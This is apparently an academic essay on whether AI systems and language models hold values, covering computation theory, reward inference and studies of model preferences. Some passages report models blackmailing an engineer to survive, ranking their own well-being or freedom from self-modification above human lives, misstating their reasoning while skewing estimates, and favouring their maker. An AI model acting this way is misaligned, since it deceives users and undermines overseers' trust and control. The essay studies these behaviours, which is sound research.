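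The best objection to his argument is that AI systems have values by his own definition. He defines values as "systematic preferences", the criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. The definition doesn't mention survival, and he grants that AI systems have implicit values in the sense that they prefer some responses to others. Self-maintenance might explain where an organism's values came from, or why it has feelings about them, but a system can have systematic preferences without it.

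People also acquire values from others. A child may learn honesty from her parents, but by the time she is forty, nobody thinks that her honesty is really theirs. Heylighen can answer that what she learned rests on drives she was born with, such as attachment to her family. But suppose she dies in prison because she refuses to sign a false confession. Evolution may explain how she became capable of such honesty, but it would still be strange to say that honesty was her own value because it helped her stay alive.

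Self-maintenance would not make a machine honest either. A bacterium that swims toward food has inherent values in Heylighen's sense, but honesty isn't one of them. If engineers gave a chatbot robots to repair its own power supply, we would have no more reason to think it valued honesty. Heylighen would say that such a machine still lacked an organism's vulnerability, since most of its hardware is insensitive to what happens to it. This may well matter to whether a machine can suffer, but it matters to whether a machine can hold a value only if holding one requires feeling something when things go wrong, and his definition of values does not require that.

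Heylighen also concludes that people need not worry about AI systems trying to dominate them, because the systems have no drive to survive or defeat rivals. But a model that absorbs preferences from human writing could absorb a preference for surviving, since human writing is full of characters who will do almost anything to stay alive. The models that blackmailed an engineer in Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios may be an example. Heylighen could say that those models had only borrowed the preference, but a borrowed preference could still lead a model to harm people.

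## Whether computation alone fixes which value a system carries

Swoboda and Lauwaert identified an agent's values by how it ranks its options. This assumes there is a fact about which ranking a machine computes. If an observer could read any ranking into any machine, then calling a program honest would reflect the observer's interpretation more than the program itself. Philosophers have examined this possibility mostly in relation to minds, but their arguments apply to values too.

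### Searle's wall and Putnam's rock

In his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argued that nothing is a computer just because of its physics. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made of, but a computer only needs parts that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s. Voltages or water pipes would do, and so would pigeons trained to peck in the right order, as the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested.

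Searle concluded that, on the textbook definition of computation, any sufficiently complex object runs any program. By that definition, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall matched the program's structure. He thought a tighter definition could probably avoid this result, but that no definition could avoid a deeper objection. He argued that 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass, and exist only relative to someone who assigns them. He compared them to chairs. A natural object might have the shape of a chair, but it does not function as one until somebody uses it or regards it as a chair.

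Hilary Putnam had already published a proof of something close to the claim about the wall in *Representation and Reality* (1988). *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof before criticising it. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them, as a traffic light moves from green to amber to red. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock lies on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07.

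1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it.
2. Let *s*₁ be the collection of physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the collection for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇.
3. Define *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇", and *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆".
4. The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*. If *a* stands for A and *b* for B, it has done what the automaton does.

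The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. It would match the rock to a lending program that processes a batch of applications already in its memory. If such a match were enough to count as running the program, we would have as much reason to call the rock fair as to call the bank's computer fair.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that the proof covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement an automaton, a system must be disposed to go from any state corresponding to A into a state corresponding to B, however it reached the first state. The rock does not meet this condition, because if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that is not on Putnam's list. Most automata also have rules for situations that do not arise in a given run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules.

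This requirement suits values well. Calling a witness honest is partly a claim about what she would do if somebody offered her money to lie. A video of her testimony reproduces everything she said in court, but it would play the same words whatever the lawyer asked. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers by defending a weaker result than Putnam's. He argues that every system open to its surroundings implements, over a limited period, the trace of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run. Requiring more than a trace may trouble people who think consciousness is computation, since it seems odd that an unused connection could affect what someone feels. It is less troubling for honesty, which depends partly on how a person would respond to bribes she has never been offered.

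Chalmers does not think his first objection is enough, because Putnam could meet it by adding two simple parts to the rock, a clock and a dial. The clock reliably goes through a sequence of different states, which makes the rock's transitions reliable. The dial stays wherever someone sets it, and its unused settings can stand for runs that never took place. A rock with both parts therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they can never respond to anything.

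Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. Suppose one machine refuses every loan without looking at the application, while another calculates at length whether the applicant deserves a loan and then refuses anyway. They behave identically. Chalmers shows that if the first machine had a dial and kept a record of its inputs, it would count as implementing the second one's automaton. (His own example is a device that always prints 0 and a program that checks whether a number is prime and then prints 0 regardless.)

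To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires the automaton's states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. He calls an automaton of this kind a combinatorial state automaton. A system could meet these requirements without performing the computation only if every region kept a record of the past states of all the regions. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers admits that a system of that size would still meet his conditions, if one could exist, and he leaves it to others to find the missing condition.

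According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, Anderson and Piccinini proposed another restriction in 2024, that the physical state should not reveal more about the course of the computation than the computational state does. By this standard, Putnam's rock is not computing, because someone who knows that it is in *s*₃ knows that the run has reached its third minute, while someone who knows only that the automaton is in state A does not.

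These replies answer the rock example and probably the wall example, but Searle's deeper objection remains. Chalmers answers that whether a system has the right causal structure for a given automaton is an objective matter. He grants that most systems implement more than one automaton and that observers can choose which to mention. Searle allows that people could discover a pattern of events in a brain that matches a program. They agree that the patterns are real but disagree about whether finding one is enough to show that something computes. For a claim about values, it matters how much the pattern leaves undetermined.

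### One circuit, two lenders

Consider a circuit with two input wires and one output wire, whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. It passes Chalmers's tests easily, because its wires are separate parts and it would respond reliably to all four combinations of inputs, even any that never occur. If a high voltage stands for 1 and a low one for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes AND. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the circuit computes OR.

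Suppose a bank uses this circuit to combine the verdicts of two loan assessors.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means "approve" | If high means "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | Both approve: loan | Both reject: no loan |
| High, low | Low | They disagree: no loan | They disagree: loan |
| Low, high | Low | They disagree: no loan | They disagree: loan |
| Low, low | Low | Both reject: no loan | Both approve: loan |

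When the assessors agree, the bank follows their verdict on either reading, but when they disagree, it refuses the loan on one reading and makes it on the other. The first bank is careful with its depositors' money, while the second gives applicants the benefit of the doubt. The same circuit works for both, so we can't tell from its voltages which bank it is in.

If 1 and 0 are only marks, "AND" and "OR" describe the same pattern in the circuit in different notation, so they don't conflict. They conflict once the marks stand for "approve" and "reject", because an applicant whose assessors disagree either gets the money or does not.

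Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives an example that doesn't depend on swapping labels. His device puts out 7 to 10 volts if both inputs are above 7 volts, 0 to 3 volts if both are below 3, and 4 to 6 volts otherwise. Let the highest range stand for 1 and the lowest for 0. The device is an AND gate if the middle range also counts as 0, and an OR gate if it counts as 1. Suppose two assessors use the device to decide on a loan, with high voltages meaning approval on both readings. If one sends 8 volts and the other sends 2, the device puts out 5, and whether the applicant gets the loan depends on whether someone counts the middle range as 1 or 0.

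Shagrir stresses that his claim is much weaker than Putnam's. He groups ordinary voltages into ordinary ranges, as engineers do, and says only that some devices implement more than one automaton at once. But the choice of grouping can make a large difference. When his gate is connected to a second device of the same general type, the two together add two binary digits under one grouping and act as a pair of OR gates under the other.

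Some critics, including Dewhurst, reply that the device has a more basic computational structure, which is neither AND nor OR. Here that structure would be the pattern among the three voltage ranges. Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) answers that this may undermine computational equivalence, because we want to say that two adding machines perform the same computation even if only one of them could also serve as a pair of OR gates. On the critics' view, the lending circuit would perform a single computation, but the description of that computation would not include approving or rejecting anyone.

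### What the wires lead to

What the circuit is connected to can determine which voltage counts as approving a loan. Suppose its output wire runs to a machine that transfers the money whenever the voltage is high. A high output then works as an approval, and an observer who reads it as a rejection will be wrong about who gets paid. The input connections matter as well. Each assessor has a green button for applicants she wants to accept and a red one for the rest. If green sends a high voltage, the bank lends only when both assessors approve. If an electrician swaps the buttons' wires, the bank lends only to applicants both assessors wanted to refuse.

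So connections to the world can settle the labels, but philosophers disagree about whether they do so by giving the voltages a meaning. Shagrir argues that they do. When a device implements several automata, he says, the relevant one depends on what the device is being used for. He imagines moving a sensor from a visual task to an auditory one, where a different automaton in the same sensor becomes relevant. He thinks that what the sensor's states represent at least partly determines which automaton is relevant.

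Gualtiero Piccinini denies that computation presupposes representation. On his account, a computer is a mechanism with the function of processing its inputs according to a rule, and what it computes is a separate question from what it represents. He can accept that something outside the device selects the automaton without accepting that this something has to be a meaning. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, criticises Piccinini's account but agrees that an account without representation would be useful, since representation is so hard to explain.

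The lending circuit partly supports each side. The payment machine responds to the voltage, not to what anybody means by it. But a high input counts as "approve" because of the assessor's opinion of the applicant, and opinions are about things. A fault in the circuit also shows why Piccinini includes functions. If a damaged component makes the output high whenever either input is high, the circuit's present behaviour could count as a different computation. The bank will say the circuit is broken, because it is relying on what the circuit is for, and that comes from the circuit's makers or users.

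It is doubtful whether a system that includes all this is still purely computation. If "the computation" means only the pattern of voltages, it does not fix whether the circuit makes the bank cautious or generous. It may fix this if it also includes what the voltages represent or what the circuit is for, but only because that brings in assessors, buttons and a payment machine. The circuit is therefore better support for Johnson and Verdicchio's view that code alone does not settle questions of value than their own argument that abstract things cannot be in concrete ones.

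Searle's view gets less support, because the bare circuit lacks a set of connections that an observer cannot supply by interpreting it differently. A visitor who has misread the manual may sincerely believe that the circuit makes the bank generous, but applicants whose assessors disagree still don't get a loan.

The circuit also makes the labels look more arbitrary than they usually are, because approving and rejecting are mirror images. A five-letter message in a substitution cipher can stand for many words, but a message of several hundred letters almost always has only one sensible solution. Similarly, a program that handles incomes, dates and addresses gives an observer far fewer ways to relabel its states and still make sense of what it does. The codebreaker does, however, have to assume that the message is in a language he knows.

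### Planners and rewards

Agreeing on what a system does may not settle what it values. If a father loses every game of chess he plays with his daughter, his moves could be those of a poor player who wants to win or a good player who wants her to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a general form of this problem. They describe an agent with three mathematical objects. A policy, *π*, states which action the agent takes in each situation. A reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent wants. A planner, *p*, is whatever turns wants into actions, including all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. The policy results from applying the planner to the reward function:

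*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer who sees only the behaviour knows *π* and has to work out both *p* and *R*. If an agent always goes left, at least three pairs of *p* and *R* explain its behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | To go left, and it does |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | To go right, but it always gets this wrong |
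| Goes left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The second row reverses the signs of both the planner and the rewards, so the two changes cancel out. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy *π*, because there is a planner *p* that produces *π* whatever reward function it receives.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, including what it would do in situations it never meets. The evidence therefore already includes the facts about unrealised inputs that ruled out Putnam's rock, and it still does not pick out one pair. In other cases, an observer can learn more about rewards by watching the agent in new surroundings, provided that it acts in its own best interests, but here that would add nothing. Some uncertainty about rewards is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the agent's ranking of its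 options unchanged, but the uncertainty here is not of that kind.

The problem matters in practice because engineers would like machines to learn what people want by watching them. A machine that chose the second row for a woman who likes going left would keep steering her to the right. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, how far an agent's results fall short of the best possible. If any reward function could be the right one, then whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

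### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the problem remains even if we prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do. Simplicity is therefore not enough to dismiss the agent that always tries to go right and always fails.

They measure the complexity of a thing, *K*, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Conversely, anyone who has the policy can write down the planner that always follows it, *p*_π, and add a reward of zero everywhere. This also takes very little extra code. For any pair (*p*, *R*) that explains the policy, therefore,

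*K*(*p*_π, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*

where *c* is a small number. The explanation on which the agent wants nothing is thus always among the simplest. The same is true of the explanation on which it wants to do exactly what it does, and of that explanation with both signs reversed.

Reversing the signs is a problem for sensible explanations as well. If (*p*, *R*) is the true account of how a person goes wrong and what she wants, then (−*p*, −*R*) explains her behaviour equally well. The two differ in length only by the code for two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

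The true account of a human being is probably more complicated than the useless ones, because it would have to specify the person's mistakes in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, not a theorem. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. They ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, which a full account would have to explain. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true account had the shortest possible name. But designing that language would require already knowing which account was true.

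Assumptions about the planner or the reward function do help, though nobody can derive them from the behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. If we assume that the agent usually gets what it wants, only the first row of the table remains, and the agent wants to go left.

A common version allows for random mistakes by assuming that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e*^*v*, where *v* is the action's value to the agent. Suppose a smoker accepts nine of every ten cigarettes that people offer him. Accepting is then nine times as likely as refusing, so its value must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. This answer is definite, but it may be wrong. If the smoker wishes every time that he had refused, his mistakes are not random, and the method counts each relapse as further evidence that he wants to smoke.

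People make assumptions of this kind whenever they judge one another. The daughter's grandmother may be sure that the father is losing on purpose because she assumes that a man who plays at a club would not accidentally leave his queen undefended eleven times in a row. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from how much such judgments agree that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. Sharing these assumptions does not make them correct, but without some assumption nobody could say what anyone wants.

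### Underdetermined values and missing values

Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result applies to humans as well as machines, so it can't by itself show that machines lack values. If it did, it would also show that the father lacked values, but he certainly either wanted to win or didn't.

A claim is underdetermined relative to a particular body of facts. If two whole numbers add up to 12, we cannot work out the first number from the total, but there is still a first number. Similarly, the father's moves do not determine what he wanted, but other facts may. He may have told his wife, or felt pleased when his daughter took his queen.

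Someone who thinks only humans have values could say that feelings like this settle what a human wants and that machines have nothing similar. That may be right, but it is a claim about feelings and needs its own evidence. People's reports of their values are not perfect evidence either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions changed people's answers.

Machines have inner workings, and these can settle more than behaviour does. Suppose engineers open the agent that always goes left. If they find a wire that sends it left regardless of anything else, the third row of the table is correct. If they find two stored numbers and a part that compares them, they can change the numbers and see whether the agent turns right. Chalmers's conditions are useful here, because a machine that compares two numbers has parts that a machine with a single fixed wire lacks.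 (Nobody can read a large language model as easily as this, so researchers rely heavily on tests.)

Looking inside the agent may not decide between the first two rows. If the engineers find −1 stored for left, 0 stored for right, and a part that selects the smaller number, they could say that the agent wants to go right and always fails, or they could call the numbers costs and say that the agent minimises them. Engineers routinely train programs to minimise a number that they call the loss, and nobody says that these programs want a high loss and fail to get it. If the number does nothing except guide the choice, "cost" seems the better word for it. The smoker is different because his wish to refuse cigarettes also makes him buy nicotine patches and avoid certain friends. Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that choosing the better word already involves a normative assumption. It does,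 but the assumption is easy to accept, because on the other description the agent has a desire that never helps it to get anything.

Sometimes no further facts exist to settle which value a system carries, just as nothing in or outside *Hamlet* settles the fictional prince's blood group. If the lending circuit is lying in a drawer, connected to nothing, and nobody has decided what to use it for, it embodies neither caution nor generosity. Once the bank installs it, facts about its use settle which value it embodies, but examining the circuit alone won't reveal them.

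## Whether attributing values to language models predicts what they do

Connecting the lending circuit to buttons and a payment machine determines which value it embodies, but nobody thinks the circuit holds caution as a value. People are much less sure about a chatbot that seems to care about honesty. Researchers have mostly tested claims that models have values by asking whether someone who credits a model with a value can predict its behavior, with mixed results so far. Philosophers disagree about what makes it literally true that something holds a value, so it is unclear what successful predictions would prove.

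### From thermostats to chatbots

The computer scientist John McCarthy defended literal attribution in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His simplest example was a thermostat, to which he attributed three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He conceded that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and considered attribution most useful for things whose inner structure people don't fully know.

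Daniel Dennett turned this usefulness into a theory of what beliefs and desires are. To take what he called the intentional stance toward something is to assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Anyone can take this stance toward a lectern, by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everybody could have predicted that without mentioning a desire. For a stockbroker, attributing a desire does add information. Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle in the broker's body, and so foresee that he would telephone an order for shares. Unless they also saw that he wanted the shares, they would not realise that he would have bought them by letter if the telephone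 had not been working.

In 2025 Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied a version of the view philosophers call interpretationism to language models. On their version, which Smolin and Wilder quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The system does not have to be conscious or have a particular internal part for each belief. The definition leaves open how good the predictions must be, so it is hard to say whether a model qualifies when the hypothesis predicts only some of its actions.

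On this view, a system cannot have beliefs without desires, or desires without beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If a chatbot tells a driver that a closed bridge is open, whether this counts against its honesty depends on whether it believed the bridge was closed. A value applies in every situation where it is relevant, so an interpretationist who attributes honesty to a chatbot should also be able to predict what it will do in situations she has not yet seen.

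Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether AI systems have internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. As evidence of representations, they cite an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Li and colleagues then trained a second program to work out the position from the model's internal activity alone, and this program got the contents of a square wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. They worry mainly that slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means.

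Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that a belief or desire is an inner state with the right role in producing behaviour. They would not call a chatbot honest just because it reliably told the truth. They would want evidence that it has internal states that represent statements as true or false, and that these states guide what it tells people. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may turn out to be the easier standard to check, since researchers can inspect everything inside a language model but not inside a person.

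Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) for starting with what chatbots plainly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than with either theory. If a chatbot answers a question, they reason, it knows something, and if it knows something, it believes it. By similar steps they conclude that it has desires and intentions, and they mean all of this literally. They also deny that mistakes and made-up answers count against this view, because people make mistakes too. The argument requires that chatbots answer questions in the sense that implies knowledge. Someone who thinks chatbots answer questions only within a game of make-believe will not grant that.

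In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers offers a way to postpone the dispute. He says that a system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and likewise for desires. Interpretationists think every quasi-belief is a belief, and philosophers who think belief requires consciousness disagree, but both can agree that a system has a quasi-belief and help to measure it. By extension, a model has a quasi-value if attributing the value to it fits its behaviour well enough, which experiments can test.

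### Choices between outcomes

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known case that language models have values in *Utility Engineering* (2025). As Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, describe the work, they presented 23 models with pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and recorded which outcome each model preferred. They then gave every outcome a utility, *μ*, and a noise level, *σ*, chosen to fit the preferences as closely as possible. In a model of this kind, the probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

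Pr(A over B) = Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose A is one point above B, B is one point above C, and the square root equals 1 for every pair. The formula gives 84% for A over B, 84% for B over C and 98% for A over C. Someone who had measured only the first two pairs could therefore predict the third, and a model whose choices went round in circles would prove her wrong.

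The fit was good, and better for larger models. It held after translation into seven languages and after changes in phrasing and capitalisation. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow. They used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another, and reported that models could prefer their own well-being to that of humans.

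Utilities that fit a fixed list of choices may not extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by writing seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from the same list, ordered from least to most desirable. The versions of one outcome might range from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. If a model prefers the cure to the middle treatment, and the middle treatment to a new library, it should also prefer the cure to the library. Otherwise its preferences are circular.

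They had 16 configurations of recent models compare each version with 30 statements from outside its ladder, 20 times each. When a model had to choose between two versions on the same ladder, it picked the better one 97% of the time on average. But when it compared the versions with an outside statement, its preference for them fell at one or more steps up the ladder in about 40% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, avoiding any such drop in 80% of cases when it reasoned before answering. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 avoided a drop in 41% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54%. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent, but it made one model from another company slightly less consistent.

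This test is strict, and few people would pass one like it every time. If a model chose the fourth version in ten of 20 trials and the fifth in nine, the whole sequence counted as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues also ran a less strict test. They fitted a formula to 80% of a ladder's comparisons and used it to predict the rest from the version's place on the ladder and the outside statement. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's version and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 92% of the time. When they shuffled the places on the ladder, that fell to 66%.

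The same models were incoherent by one measure but quite predictable by another. An interpretationist has more reason to care about the second, because interpretationism requires only sufficiently good predictions. The reversals matter more to someone relying on a single choice. With reasoning on, models kept the order in 89% of cases about life and species but only 39% of cases about personal freedom, so an attribution may predict choices well on one subject and badly on another.

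### The same choice in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held when the questions were reworded, but people rarely ask a chatbot a bare question about lives and money. Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and also with no writing task. The 50 outcomes included deaths averted in seven regions of the world, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself.

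Each model ranked the outcomes in nearly the same order across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between its rankings in two tasks, where 1 would mean the same order. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two tasks, and for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five conditions was about two and a half times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above averting one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three conditions.

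Noise alone does not explain these changes. In a related experiment on how models rank countries, changing the task significantly changed one Llama model's choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the prompt and 5% for changing the randomness of its answers. All five models also shifted in the same direction in some tasks, favouring Global South countries more in a vlog script and Global North countries more when there was no task. Trhlik and colleagues infer that a prompt without a task is another context rather than a neutral view of the model's values.

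One explanation is that a model has different values in different tasks. Another is that it has the same values throughout but different ideas about what the reader expects, as a speechwriter can make different arguments for a newspaper and for a school prize day without changing her values. The vlog task in particular required the model to write in the first person as the user. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these explanations. Either way, researchers can't safely apply a model's exchange rates from one task to another, which is a serious problem for a theory that identifies values by what they predict.

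### Surveys, ratings and behaviour

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that language models do have values. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, and placed the models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents in one space built from Schwartz's ten basic values. Most of the models were farther from the country they most resembled than any two countries were from each other. The models also clustered in a narrow region. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country did, though one person who answered a survey a thousand times would probably also vary less than her whole country does.

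Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that language models have values depends on their definition. They define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" that its judgments reflect across many contexts. They use Schwartz's ten values but drop his requirement that values be tied to feeling. Someone who thinks that a thing without feelings has no values can therefore accept their measurements and reject their conclusion. The definition also requires stability, for which some of their evidence is indirect. To show that models drift back to fixed stances, they report that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept giving the same wrong answers when matching emoji to tweets, but repeated errors of this kind don't obviously reflect a value.

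A model's answers to survey questions would be better evidence of values if they predicted its other responses. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, took 206 questions from the same survey and had GPT-4 Turbo write everyday scenes in which people with opposite answers would act differently. One question asks how important family is. In its scene, someone's wife suggests that her elderly parents move in, and the two responses are to agree or to look for an assisted-living home nearby. The researchers compared each model's survey answers with how highly it rated the actions.

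The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 means the survey answers account for only 9% of the variation in the ratings. Some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one, and two Qwen models had the highest, around 0.4. All the models were open models from 2025 or earlier with at most 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for current systems. Some of the scenes may also be poor tests, since a man who puts his family first could have good reasons for preferring an assisted-living home. But the models only had to rate the actions, and predicting what a model does when it is carrying out a task could well be harder.

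In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) came closer to observing behaviour by looking for values that influenced answers when they should not have. In one experiment, they asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend: if the estimate was above a threshold, they would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. The researchers swapped the causes in half of the trials. They set the threshold at the model's median answer without the bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would favour the good cause about half the time.

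Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that would bring about the good donation about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. In one trial with Claude Opus 4.6, the good donation required an estimate below 40 million. In its reasoning, the model started at 54 million and lowered its estimate to 48, 41 and then 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was ignoring the bet and giving its honest best estimate. Anyone who concluded from those statements that the model valued honest estimates above good outcomes would have made the wrong prediction.

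The experiment is weaker evidence about which value was at work. Betley and colleagues inferred a concern for good outcomes from the same behaviour that the concern was supposed to explain, and they admit that such an inference can go wrong. The bias was at or near its strongest when nothing depended on the estimate except whether the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked. Claude models were also biased, though less so, toward estimates that let the user and not the friend choose the charity. A wish to please the user or to spare people embarrassment would explain some of this as well as a concern for charity does. (This is a practical case of behaviour failing to determine what an agent wants.)

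In another of the researchers' experiments, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic, which makes them. GPT models did not favor their maker, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which leisure activities they preferred and then, in separate conversations, asked them to choose at random between two activities for a user. GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. A preference measured in one setting thus predicted choices in another, even though the user had asked for a random choice.

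This is consistent with the weak correlations that Shen and colleagues found, because a preference for one activity over another is much more specific than an opinion about the importance of family, and the models were newer. Betley and colleagues also claim less than Zhang and colleagues. They use "values" to mean preferences that reflect general principles, and they don't assume that a model pursues these in every context. For example, a model could favour its maker when asked about investments but not when asked about jobs.

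### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder's experiment shows what a more demanding test would look like, although they measured beliefs and not values. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models considered whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, judged whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and predicted which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. For each case, they used three prompts to ask how probable something was, for example that the player was the werewolf, and 13 to ask for a decision that depended on it.

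They then tested the hypothesis that a single hidden number, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The number is between 0 and 1 and represents how strongly the model believes that, say, the patient is ill. For a decision with two options, they assumed that

logit Pr(act) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*), with *β* > 0

where logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The formula requires the model to become more likely to act as its belief gets stronger. The values of *α* and *β* can differ between prompts but not between patients. Without some restriction of this kind the test would be empty, because one number with enough decimal places can encode any set of answers.

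Smolin and Wilder stated the stakes for most of the decisions. Suppose they tell the model that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as testing a healthy one. If *z* is the probability that the patient is sick, testing is the better choice when 4*z* is greater than 1 − *z*, or when *z* is above 20%. They also presented this decision as a bet that pays four to one, and as an instruction to act if the probability is above 20%. A model that believes the patient has a 25% chance of being ill should act in all three versions. If missing a sick patient is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 33%, and the same model should not act.

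To test the hypothesis, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* for new cases from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the most capable models, they also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two domains and applied it to the third. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference.

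The best models' own statements were informative. A single answer about how probable something was gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have degrees of belief, because their decisions still follow the hidden number, but that they do not act on those beliefs consistently.

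A similar test for values would be harder. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt specified how to weigh the two possible mistakes, so the model's aims were given and only its beliefs were unknown. To measure honesty, researchers would have to do the reverse, for example by making the facts plain and varying how much a lie would spare someone's feelings or earn the company. They would then have to estimate the weight the model gives to honesty from one kind of answer, such as advice to a friend, and use that estimate to predict another kind of behavior, such as whether the model admits its own mistake while working on a spreadsheet.

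Such a test could borrow from the other experiments. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders supply a restriction like *β* > 0, since a model that values honesty should resist a lie more as the lie gets worse. Trhlik and colleagues' results show why the prediction must also carry over from one task to another. The attribution should also predict behavior better than a hypothesis that attributes no value, such as that the model does whatever the wording of the prompt suggests. Otherwise it would help no more than attributing to the lectern a desire to stay where it is.

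### Weights, persona or conversation

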